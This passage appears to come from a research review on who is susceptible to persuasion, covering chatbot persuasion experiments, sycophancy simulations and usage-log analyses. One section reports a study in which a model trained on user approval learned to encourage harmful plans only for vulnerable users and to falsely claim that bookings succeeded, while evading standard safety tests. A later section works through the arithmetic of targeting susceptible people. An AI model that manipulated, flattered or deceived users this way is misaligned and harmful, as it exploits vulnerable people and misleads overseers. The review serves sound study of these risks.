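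Costello and colleagues compared many traits at once and found that only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently predicted larger effects. They also fitted causal forests after seeing the data, and trust in AI and age ranked among the most important traits in both experiments. Each also ranked among the most important in one of the later election studies. Trust in AI has stronger support than age because it also stood out in the ordinary regression. But people who trust AI may differ in other ways, so raising someone's trust would not necessarily make them easier to persuade.

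The forest's estimates of the average reduction in belief ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points across subgroups. The most affected subgroup moved about three times as far as the least affected, but belief fell in every subgroup. Among people with minimal trust in AI, the median estimate was still 9.8 points.

Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, reports that 61% of people who tried a public version of the chatbot were less certain of their theory after the conversation, 23% were equally certain and 17% were more certain. Individual changes covered the whole possible range, from a fall of 100 points to a rise of 100.

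These figures do not reliably show how much the chatbot's effects varied between people. The website had no control group, and its visitors were mostly highly educated Democrats who had chosen to test themselves against a debunking chatbot. The certainty slider started at 50, so people who clicked past it both times appeared unmoved. Others were probably joking. Dollman, who had not yet separated sincere users from the rest, warns that the scale is trustworthy only for those who engaged sincerely. Even sincere users' answers fluctuate. A four-week Italian study addressed this problem by measuring people repeatedly.

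### Resistance among the most invested

How far people moved also depended on how important the conspiracy theory was to their worldview. Among people who gave their theory the highest importance rating, Costello and colleagues found an average reduction of 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), which was smaller than the overall average. Some people in this group may not have moved at all.

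In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report from their own reading of the experiment's transcripts that resistance was central among the participants most invested in a theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive or too trusting of official sources, and one told it to "take a hike". Others accused chatbots in general of having liberal programmers.

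Wardle and colleagues suggest that the conversations may have strengthened some of these people's beliefs. That is possible, but their article doesn't report how often beliefs strengthened, and angry replies are poor evidence that they did, as in Coppock's Thanksgiving example. A stronger test would check whether large increases in belief were more common among highly invested people in the treated group than among those in the control group.

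### Whether stronger persuaders widen the differences

Suppose a weak chatbot moves people who trust AI by 6 points and people who distrust it by 2. A stronger chatbot might double both effects, to 12 and 4, which would widen the gap from 4 points to 8 but keep the ratio at three to one. Or it might add 6 points to each, giving 12 and 8, which would keep the gap at 4 points but lower the ratio to three to two. The gap could even narrow if the more easily persuaded group got so close to the end of the opinion scale that it could move little further.

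The closest evidence comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with a placebo and pooled across the two topics.

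| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 2.1 |

The most persuasive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the largest difference in points, but its ratio was almost the same as that of Grok 4, the least persuasive. This would happen if a stronger persuader multiplied everyone's response by a similar amount. But the evidence is thin, because Claude's difference exceeds Grok's by 5.4 points with a standard error of about 8.

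The two columns also describe different kinds of people, because opponents of the policies heard arguments for them and supporters heard arguments against them. Chen and colleagues point out that the asymmetry could come from the participants, the models, the two topics or who signs up for such surveys.

Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that could use facts or a much weaker one that could not, which allows another rough test. With the stronger chatbot, the effect depended slightly less on initial preference in Canada and slightly more in Poland, but both differences could easily be due to chance. None of these experiments directly tests whether a stronger persuader widens the gap between people who trust AI and people who do not.

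In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a campaign video. Each answer counted as either support or not, so the chatbots must have changed the answers of at least a fifth of participants. Some participants may have been humouring the researchers, who asked immediately after the conversation. But an effect this large cannot come from just a few unusually susceptible people in every thousand, although such people could still exist.

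A direct test would randomly assign people to a weaker or a stronger model and check whether the stronger model's extra persuasion differed between groups defined by traits measured beforehand. Chen and colleagues already assigned the models at random and recorded each participant's age, gender, party and ideology, so a reanalysis could compare the models across those groups. To test whether the difference varies with trust in AI, they would need a new experiment that measures trust before the conversation.

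## Measuring the same people repeatedly

A single conversation can't show whether the people who moved furthest are easy to persuade or just happened to move that day. Someone may raise a rating by 30 points because the argument was new to them, because they misread the scale the first time, or because they tend to give way to whoever is arguing. Someone who tends to give way should move again next week on a different subject. Researchers can check this by testing each person many times, both with and without a persuasive message.

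### Separating a trait from noise

Suppose a typical message moves half of a population by 1 point and the other half by 3, so the average effect is 2 points and the standard deviation of the effects is 1. Each rating also fluctuates for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10. A researcher asks each person to rate 40 unrelated claims and shows them a message supporting each of 20 claims chosen at random. The researcher estimates the effect on each person by subtracting their average rating without a message from their average rating with one. The noise in this estimate has a variance of 100/20 + 100/20, or 10.

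Noise that is unrelated to the true effects can only add to their variance, so raw individual estimates look more spread out than the true effects are. Here the true effects have a variance of 1, while the raw estimates have a variance of 11 and a standard deviation of 3.3, over three times the true one. As a result, about 27% of people appear to move backwards, although nobody does.

Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each raw estimate towards the average:

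shrunk estimate = average + reliability × (raw estimate − average).

Reliability is the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the raw estimates, here 1/11. A person with a raw estimate of 7.5 points gets a shrunk estimate of 2 + 5.5/11, or 2.5 points. With 200 claims of each kind instead of 20, the noise variance would fall to 1 and reliability would rise to 1/2. Researchers don't know the true variance in advance, but they can estimate it from how well people's results on some claims predict their results on others.

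Ordinary shrinkage works best when true effects follow a bell curve, and it can hide a heavy tail. Suppose everyone moves 1.95 points and one person in 1,000 moves a further 50. With 20 claims of each kind, the reliability is 0.2, so someone with a raw estimate of 52 points gets a shrunk estimate of 12. Yet noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 would practically never produce a raw estimate that high. Anyone looking for rare, extreme responses should also check the most extreme raw estimates, or fit a model that allows for a heavy tail.

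### The search for a general trait

In the 1950s, psychologists at Yale University studied whether some people are generally easier to persuade than others. In *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*, Janis and Hovland (1959) defined a "persuasibility factor" as any attribute linked to consistent differences in how people respond to one or more classes of communication. This definition includes a tendency to yield to almost anyone as well as a tendency to yield only to experts.

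Irving Janis and Peter Field (1959) tested whether some people are easier to persuade in general, whatever the topic. They gave high-school students persuasive messages on several unrelated topics. On each topic, one message argued for a position and a later one argued against it. Arguing both sides matters because a student who already half agrees with a message will move towards it easily, while one who moves one way and then back is more likely to be persuadable in general. Students who yielded on one topic tended to yield on others, but the correlations were mostly low.

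Susceptibility to persuasion can be a measurable trait even if people's movement on one topic correlates only weakly with their movement on another. If movement on any two topics correlates at 0.1, for example, a person's average movement over ten topics would correlate at 0.53 with their average over another ten. But with a correlation of 0.1, how far someone moved on one topic barely helps predict how far they will move on the next.

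Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood (1992) pooled earlier studies to see whether self-esteem and intelligence predict how easily people are influenced. People with moderate self-esteem were more easily influenced than people with low or high self-esteem. Less intelligent people were more easily influenced than more intelligent people.

William McGuire's reception-yielding model explains how people with moderate self-esteem can be easier to persuade than people with low or high self-esteem. A message changes someone's mind only if the person takes it in (reception) and then accepts it (yielding), so the chance of persuasion is the chance of reception multiplied by the chance of yielding after reception. People with low self-esteem may be too withdrawn or distracted to follow an argument, while people with high self-esteem may follow it but trust their own opinion more. For example, if people with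 low, moderate and high self-esteem have a 30%, 60% and 90% chance of reception, and a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of then yielding, their chances of being persuaded are 27%, 36% and 27%.

The curve flattens or disappears if nearly everyone can follow the message. People then differ only in how readily they yield, and those least confident in their own judgement move most. This could explain the result for intelligence, since experimenters often use simple messages. It also means the same trait can make a person easier to persuade with a slogan and harder to persuade with a technical argument, which is a problem for any single ranking of people by susceptibility.

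### Appeals that work on some people and not others

Differences between people look much larger when researchers study particular kinds of appeal. In *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, Kaptein and Eckles (2012) studied influence strategies, which are standard ways to make an offer more attractive, such as citing an expert, mentioning how many people have bought the product or saying that supplies are limited. In two experiments, they exposed each participant to the strategies repeatedly to estimate the effect of each strategy on each person.

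In the first experiment, the strategies had significantly positive effects on average, but the estimated effects were negative for many participants. The second experiment produced the same pattern over three weekly sessions. Passing moods therefore can't explain the differences, because someone who was annoyed by an appeal only on a bad day would not keep reacting badly for weeks. Personality questionnaires, including one on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard), explained only a small part of the variation.

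This is good evidence of stable differences, but weaker evidence that the appeals backfired. Statistical models of individual effects usually assume a bell curve. Suppose an appeal moves one person in five by 10 points and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 2 points and the standard deviation is 4. A bell curve with those values puts 31% of people below zero, even though the appeal pushed nobody the wrong way. If researchers have only a few noisy measurements of each person, a positive effect concentrated in a few people can therefore look like a mix of widespread persuasion and backfire. Real backfire is also plausible here, since a warning that only three rooms are left at this price irritates some people.

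Kaptein and Eckles conclude that marketers should adapt their strategies to individuals. That advice makes more sense if people who ignore appeals to experts respond well to appeals to popularity, as in the matched-messages population, than if the same people respond most to every appeal. Personality questionnaires captured little of the variation in responses, which fits the idea that a persuader learns more from someone's past reactions than from their traits.

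### Believing what one has heard before

The largest body of repeated measurements concerns a much simpler influence, repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even though repetition adds no evidence. The average effect is modest. Across 567 people, Henderson, Simons and Barr found an average rating of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. The effect appeared whether people saw the statement again immediately or after a day, a week or a month.

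Psychologists long disagreed about whether some people are reliably more prone to the truth effect. Warren (2019) reported a series of experiments in which differences in how people think did not predict the effect's size. *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* describes two experiments in which researchers measured the same people twice. The size of a person's effect the first time poorly predicted its size the second time. According to the paper, a search for personality predictors is bound to fail if researchers can't measure the effect reliably in each individual.

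Too few measurements per person could explain many of these failures. *A Psychometrics of Individual Differences in the Truth Effect* analysed many existing data sets and found that reliability varied widely between studies. It used the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares true variation between people with the noise in a single response. Unlike reliability, this ratio does not depend on how many statements each person rated. It does depend on the choice of statements, the sample and the setting, so adding more statements does not always make a poor design reliable.

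De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected far more data on each person. They tested 113 people in Belgium and 430 in the UK, each in five sessions over 33 days. This gave 108,600 truth judgments, or 200 per person and 40 per session. The size of the effect varied from person to person, from practically nothing to large, and was stable over time. It was modestly related to people's Preference for Fluency, a measure of how much they like information that is easy to process.

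The researchers found no one who consistently believed statements less after seeing them repeated, although some reanalyses of single-session experiments had suggested that a minority react this way. Even if the researchers could have recognized every case, finding none among 543 people would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%, by the rule of three. The difference from Kaptein and Eckles's negative estimates may be partly statistical, but people also have less reason to resent repetition than a sales pitch.

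The distribution of effects also appears lopsided. According to the revised abstract of *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, many participants had stable effects that were small or close to zero, while relatively few had large ones. Of the repeated-measurement studies here, this result is closest to the concentrated population. But "relatively few" out of 543 people could mean 20 or 100, and either would be a far larger share than a few people in every ten thousand. A large effect here is also a higher truth rating for some familiar statements, which is far from a new conviction that reorganizes someone's life.

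How easily repetition sways someone may also have little to do with how easily arguments do. A chatbot that repeats the same false claim every day would presumably have more effect on people who are more swayed by repetition, but nobody has tested whether those people's views also shift more in a debate.

### Four weekly conversations with a chatbot

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 Italians through four weekly chatbot conversations in a project called Talk2AI. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a small Mistral model. Each person discussed the same topic in all four conversations, either climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation.

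Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their view. Each conversation had ten rounds, and in the first three the website offered ready-made replies that challenged the chatbot, including one that began "What you wrote is incorrect because". Afterwards participants rated how strong their initial arguments were, how much the conversation had changed their views, and how human the chatbot seemed. They also said how much of a hypothetical 100 euros they would keep rather than give to charity.

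People who began with strong convictions mostly kept them, and answers typically changed by about 10 points on a 100-point scale from one week to the next. Reported opinion change varied more between people. Its strongest predictor was trust in language models, which was also the most important trait in Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition also reported more change.

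The factors Carrillo and colleagues measured, including personality, age, education, the topic, the model and the emotional tone of the conversation, explained 17.4% of the variance in reported opinion change. When they gave each participant an individual baseline, the explained share rose to 55.4%. The extra 38 percentage points come from differences between participants that persisted from week to week and that the measured factors did not capture. That is 46% of the variance those factors left unexplained, so two reports by the same person in different weeks would correlate at about 0.46 after adjusting for them.

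The design cannot show that the 38 points reflect stable differences in susceptibility, because every participant talked to an AI about the topic every week. There was no control condition in which people wrote about their views without an AI or talked to a chatbot about something else. Suppose one person reports a change of 60 points every week and another reports 20. The first may have moved further, or may choose higher numbers on sliders. The repetition study avoids this problem because it compares each person's ratings of repeated statements with their ratings of new ones, which cancels out a habit of giving high ratings.

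Talk2AI also kept each participant on one topic, so it could not distinguish people who are persuadable in general from people with one unsettled opinion. A participant who had never thought about maths anxiety might report a change of mind every week and yet never change their mind about climate change. Janis and Field could make this distinction because they used unrelated topics.

Self-reports are a particular problem when the predictors are trust and agreeableness. Someone who likes chatbots, or who likes to please, may say out of courtesy that a conversation influenced them. Carrillo and colleagues write that the answers are better read as a sense of having been influenced than as stable changes of belief, and they list self-report among the study's limitations. The measured factors explained only 5.5% of the variance in how much money people said they would keep.

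A machine-learning model did better than the 17.4%. In cross-validation, it explained about 34% of the variance in reported opinion change. That figure could be too high if some of a person's four sessions were in the training data and others in the test data. The model could then have matched people by details such as age and household size and based its predictions on their answers in the training data.

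The survey company invited 2,545 adults chosen to represent Italians aged 18 to 69. Only 814 finished all four conversations, and 770 of them passed quality checks. People who dislike chatbots were probably more likely to decline or drop out, so the 30% who remained may differ from other Italians in trust, the trait that mattered most in the results.

The title's claim that language models can persuade "only" susceptible people goes further than the evidence. To support it, the researchers would have to show that people with low trust did not move at all compared with a control group. They found that reported change rises with trust, which would also happen if the chatbots moved everyone but moved trusting people more. Costello and colleagues, who did have a control group, estimated that conspiracy beliefs fell even among people with minimal trust in AI.

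### Looking for a persuadable type

Personality predicts susceptibility much less consistently than trust does. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, asked 1,199 Americans on Mechanical Turk for their opinions on free trade and on slowing the economy to counter climate change. Each person then read a counterargument to their view, attributed to an unbiased expert report, and answered again on the same 0-to-10 scale.

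| Response to the counterargument | Climate and the economy | Free trade |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 48.9% | 47.7% |
| Moved towards it | 43.4% | 43.0% |
| Moved away from it | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Average movement among those who moved towards it | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |

Of those who moved towards the counterargument, 30% on climate and 26% on trade switched sides, while the rest only softened their position.

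There was no control group, and some people would have given a different number the second time even without the counterargument. The 8% to 9% who moved away from the counterargument may be a rough guide to how common such changes are, though some of them may have reacted against it. The half who didn't move may include people who were persuaded by less than the one point needed to change their answer.

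Nai and colleagues tested whether eight personality traits predicted how far people moved and, among those who moved, who changed sides. Conscientious people moved less and narcissistic people moved more. Extraverts and people high in psychopathy were more likely to change sides, and agreeable people were less likely to. Openness and emotional stability made no clear difference. Most of these associations were weak, and several were clear for only one issue or only when the researchers pooled both.

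Of the five traits with an apparent effect, only conscientiousness affected persuasion in the direction the researchers had predicted. They had expected agreeable people to be easier to persuade, and extraverts, narcissists and people high in psychopathy to be harder. To explain the surprising results, they suggest, for example, that agreeable people soften their opinion to avoid conflict without giving it up. That explanation may be right, but it was made to fit the result. The analysis also left out everyone who moved away from the counterargument, so it can't show which traits predict the full range of responses.

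The two studies also found opposite patterns for agreeableness. Agreeable Italians reported that chatbots had changed their views more, while agreeable Americans were less likely to switch sides. Both results would make sense if agreeable people like to concede a little, but neither study tested this.

A more direct test for a persuadable type of person would ignore personality and check whether the same people moved on both issues. If movement on climate were unrelated to movement on trade, about 19% of people would have moved towards the counterargument both times (43.4% of 43.0%). A much higher figure would be evidence for a persuadable type, although careless respondents whose answers change at random could also raise it.

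### A wide spread or a heavy tail

The experiments with repeated statements and commercial appeals leave little doubt that people differ stably in how they respond to a given kind of influence, and that these differences can be at least as large as the average effect. A general tendency to yield across topics seems real but weak. For chatbots, Talk2AI shows stable differences in what people report, but it is still unknown how much of this is persuasion.

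Even large differences of this kind don't necessarily produce a heavy tail. Suppose true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 2 points and a standard deviation of 4. The most responsive 4% of people would then account for about 21% of the total effect, compared with all of it in the concentrated population. Only one person in 10,000 would move more than about 17 points, and a shift of 50 points would be 12 standard deviations above the average. A spread this wide can't explain people who go from doubt to near-certainty, so there would have to be another cause, such as a much larger dose, an illness or a separate class of highly susceptible people.

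None of these studies shows such a class, but they had little chance of finding one. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population and joins survey panels at the usual rate, the 1,313 people in the repetition study and Talk2AI would include one or two of its members. Those members would have been hard to notice in Talk2AI, because many ordinary participants put the slider at exactly 0, 50 or 100.

The number of measurements needed per person depends on the study's aim. Ranking ordinary people by susceptibility with a reliability of 0.8 would take 50 persuasive and 50 control conversations with each person, if true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points and ratings fluctuate with a standard deviation of 10. At nine minutes per conversation, that is 15 hours per participant. Finding extreme responders takes only about five conversations of each type, because the noise in a person's estimate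 would then have a standard deviation of 6.3 points and an effect of 50 points would stand out. But the study would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one person from a group as rare as one in 10,000. If that person is susceptible only to flattering ideas about their own importance, ten conversations about tuition fees and the minimum wage would not reveal it.

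## Simulations of how a chatbot could affect a susceptible minority

People on the verge of a delusion rarely join survey panels, and no ethics board would let researchers try to induce one. Some researchers have therefore simulated both the users and the conversations. Two of these simulations show how a chatbot could do great harm to a few people and little to everyone else. They don't measure how common this is, because they involved no real users.

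### A chatbot trained on its users' approval

Developers usually train chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but ratings from users, such as a thumbs up, are free and plentiful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could go wrong if a developer used user ratings for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever scored well.

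The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. In their main test, it played a therapist to simulated users with problems such as gambling, drinking or violence. Another copy of Llama rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down", then adjusted the chatbot to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. They repeated this cycle with the adjusted chatbot and new simulated users until the ratings stopped rising.

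Each user came with background notes, like the memory that some commercial chatbots keep. The notes on vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. These users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed the harmful thing they were tempted to do. The notes on other users suggested that they were independent, and those users preferred replies that were kind but set limits.

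In this simulation, a "vulnerable" user is someone whose approval a chatbot can win by endorsing a bad plan. Each therapy conversation ended after one reply, so the simulation shows what the chatbot learned to say but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll says it treated the other 98% appropriately or much as it had before training. In one example, the researchers gave the chatbot two almost identical profiles of a restaurant owner who shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. When the profile described him as open to feedback, the chatbot praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When the profile described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were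 weak and that he should assert his dominance.

Vulnerable users received harmful replies about equally often whatever their share of the population, according to the researchers' blog post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than the share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training text. If so, a company with a billion users might have enough examples of even a very rare kind of person, although the 2% share used in the simulations is still 200 times as large as a share of 0.01%.

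The notes also made the task easy by nearly stating who was vulnerable. In the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report harder tests, in which half of the users were vulnerable. In one, the only clue was whether the notes linked the user to red or blue, and the chatbot learned to exploit this clue even faster. In others, the chatbot had no notes and the users' opening messages were identical or hard to tell apart, so it had to judge from the next message. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

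### Why average scores missed it, and what the fixes did

If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that gives harmful replies to all of them and to nobody else will still behave well in 98% of conversations. Standard safety tests missed the harmful replies because their questions don't include notes about the user. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the chatbot looked slightly safer on these tests, where lower scores are better. Its scores on two tests of sycophancy (a tendency to agree with and flatter the user) fell from 0.14 to 0.13 and from 0.31 to 0.30, and its toxicity score fell from 0.12 to 0.10.

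Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful replies, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, though, it improved the test scores, cutting toxicity to 0.04, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped somewhat in the therapy setting, but borderline conversations still passed the filter. The chatbot learned from them that endorsing users' plans was rewarded, and it went on to endorse much worse plans. In a separate setting with a broken booking system, the chatbot trained without the filter learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Filtering the data led it to talk people out of booking instead, for example by warning someone that the subtitles at a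 film festival could be tiring.

The filter detected most of the harmful therapy replies the trained chatbot produced. Blocking replies before they reach the user might therefore work better than cleaning the training data, at least when the harm is obvious.

The researchers chose how the vulnerable users would respond, so the simulation cannot show that many real people respond that way. It does show that if such users exist and a model can recognize them, training on approval can be enough to make the model target them, even if nobody intends it. The result is from 2024, and the models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

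Later work with real users confirms part of what the simulations found. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama on the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot give to about one message in 1,000. In a live test, the version trained most heavily on hearts received 28% more of them, or roughly 13 per 10,000 messages instead of 10, but scored worse on helpfulness and safety. Such training could produce repetitive farewells like "Bye! Sending Love!", and the system that predicted hearts sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores.

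OpenAI has also had to withdraw updates that made its models overly flattering. *Position* (2026) treats such flattery as a predictable result of training on approval. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that more capable models sometimes become more sycophantic over a long exchange than less capable ones do.

These results support the claim that training on approval produces chatbots that seek approval, but they are much weaker evidence that a deployed chatbot singles out vulnerable people. The 28% increase, for example, is an average over all messages, so it would be the same if every extra heart came from a small group of devoted users.

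### How a rational user can spiral into a false belief

Williams and colleagues built differences between users into their simulation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, instead gave every simulated user the same starting belief and the same way of reasoning. The user is unsure about a claim that is in fact false, such as "vaccines are dangerous". Each round has four steps:

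1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. A user who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to the false claim.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence best supports the user's stated opinion, inventing it if necessary.
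4. The user updates their belief and the next round begins.

The user follows Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

At first, Chandra and colleagues assume that the user believes every reply is impartial. A report that supports the false claim then multiplies the user's odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a report against it divides them by 1.5.

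Suppose the user starts with a 50% belief in the false claim and the chatbot is always sycophantic. If the user voices the false claim first, the chatbot supports it and the user's belief rises to 60%. The user is now more likely to voice the claim again and receive more support. The last column of the table follows from these rules if the conversation has no time limit.

| Supporting reports minus opposing reports | Odds that the claim is true | User's belief in the claim | Chance of eventually becoming 99% sure |
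|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 74% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% | 90% |
| 3 | 3.38 | 77% | 97% |
| 12 | 130 | 99.2% | Already there |

Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a user becoming at least 99% sure of the false claim. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from 0% to 100% of replies. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and occurred in half of the conversations when all were. With no time limit, the chance of a spiral under the same rules is 0.8% for an impartial chatbot and about 31% for one that is sycophantic in half its replies. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that 50% to 70% of frontier models' replies are sycophantic.

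A chatbot that made up evidence at random also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic one did. The damage therefore comes both from false information and from the feedback between the user's opinions and the chatbot's replies.

### True statements and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues then limited the chatbot to true reports. This reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. When the user voices the false claim, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for an impartial reply. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, most of the true reports from a fully sycophantic chatbot support it. With no time limit, about 15% of users would spiral.

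Next, they simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how often it is. Spirals became much rarer, but were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, the user quickly noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot. With this user, a chatbot limited to true reports caused more spirals than one that could invent evidence, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

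A general limit on Bayesian reasoning explains why forewarning helps so much. Someone who starts at even odds and correctly understands how the evidence reaches them has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. For the forewarned user, this limit applies to the average risk across all levels of sycophancy, so the risk at a particular level can be higher. The "ideal Bayesian" who spirals half the time makes no arithmetic errors but starts with the seriously mistaken assumption that a sycophantic chatbot is impartial.

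A 1% risk would still affect many people if it applied to every user of a popular chatbot. But the simulated user hears about the subject only from the chatbot. When the user is nearly certain of the false claim, a fully sycophantic chatbot that invents evidence supports it every time, and it would take more than five impartial reports from other sources per chatbot reply to move the user back toward the truth. If the chatbot can report only truths, it would take about one and a half.

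The model also leaves out flattery of the user, which is common in real spirals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of chatbot messages in the logs it studied told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

### Extreme outcomes without an extreme type of person

These simulated users all start out identical, yet some end up nearly certain of the truth and others nearly certain of the falsehood. Chance creates small differences in the first few rounds, and the feedback amplifies them. The effect can therefore be concentrated in some users even if none were more susceptible, had more exposure or were already ill. Because the users were identical at the start, no questionnaire given beforehand could have identified those who would spiral.

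Prior inclination can still matter a great deal, because feedback can turn a modest difference between two people into a very large one. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, a user who starts 23% sure of the false claim has less than a 3% chance of spiralling, while one who starts at 60% has a 74% chance.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a different mathematical model. Above a critical threshold, sycophantic feedback strengthens the user's existing belief, and opinion can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional. The rules Chandra and colleagues used also imply a threshold. If the chatbot can invent evidence and more than a sixth of its replies are sycophantic, a user nearly certain of the false claim will on average hear more support for it than opposition. If the chatbot can report only truths, the threshold is about 42%. Below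 these levels, further conversation tends to correct the belief.

### The arithmetic of finding susceptible people

If 5% of people account for half the total movement, a persuader who reaches only them has ten times the average effect per contact (50/5). If the average effect is 2 points, those people move 20 points on average and everyone else moves about 1.

A persuader who targets only the susceptible also gives up the other half of the movement. That loss is hard to justify if another message costs almost nothing, as it does for a chatbot. Targeting makes more sense when contact is expensive or when the message puts other people off. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, harmful encouragement did put most users off, and they gave it low ratings. If encouragement gains as much approval from a vulnerable user as it loses from anyone else, it raises expected approval only when the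 user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among others before a user who shows it is more likely than not to be vulnerable.

Rarer groups are harder to find. If 0.1% of a million people are susceptible, a detector that catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 susceptible people and 9,990 others.

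| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 900 | 100 |
| Not susceptible | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 people flagged, or about 8%, are susceptible. The detector is rarely wrong about any one person, but people who aren't susceptible outnumber those who are by 999 to 1.

This result is excellent for a persuader, because one flagged person in 12 is susceptible, compared with one in 1,000 in the whole population. If susceptible people move 50 points and nobody else moves, messaging only flagged people raises the average effect per message from 0.05 points to 4.1. A false alarm wastes one message, and missing a susceptible person only loses a chance to persuade them.

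Someone trying to protect users faces the same numbers, but mistakes do much more harm. Suspending every flagged account or calling each person's family would wrong 11 people for every one it might help, and some of them would probably stop confiding in the chatbot. The 100 people the detector misses may come to serious harm. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the people who need help.

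A second test can make it more likely that a flagged person is susceptible. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, 810 susceptible people and about 100 others would be flagged by both, so 89% of those flagged twice would be susceptible. In practice the two tests would probably make some of the same mistakes, since both could easily flag a novelist writing about a conspiracy.

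Protectors can also choose a response that does little harm when the detector is wrong, such as making the chatbot less flattering to flagged users. Making it less flattering to everyone requires no detector, and would also help in the situation Chandra and colleagues simulated, where there is no susceptible type of user. A detector there would have to follow the conversation and act early, because a user who is 77% convinced already has a 97% chance of spiralling if the chatbot is fully sycophantic.

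## Usage records from deployed chatbots

AI companies hold records of a very large number of real conversations, which could help show how often chatbots draw people into false beliefs. Anthropic and OpenAI have published estimates of how often signs of delusion appear.

### False beliefs in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as technical work, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

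One scale rated the potential for "reality distortion", meaning that the conversation could lead the user to believe false things. The potential is mild if Claude lets a minor error pass, moderate if it endorses a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information. In the rating guide, an example of moderate potential is Claude agreeing that clicking sounds are telltale signs of a neighbour spying through a smart TV, and an example of severe potential is Claude confirming that a user's dead mother is sending messages and that the user should obey her about money.

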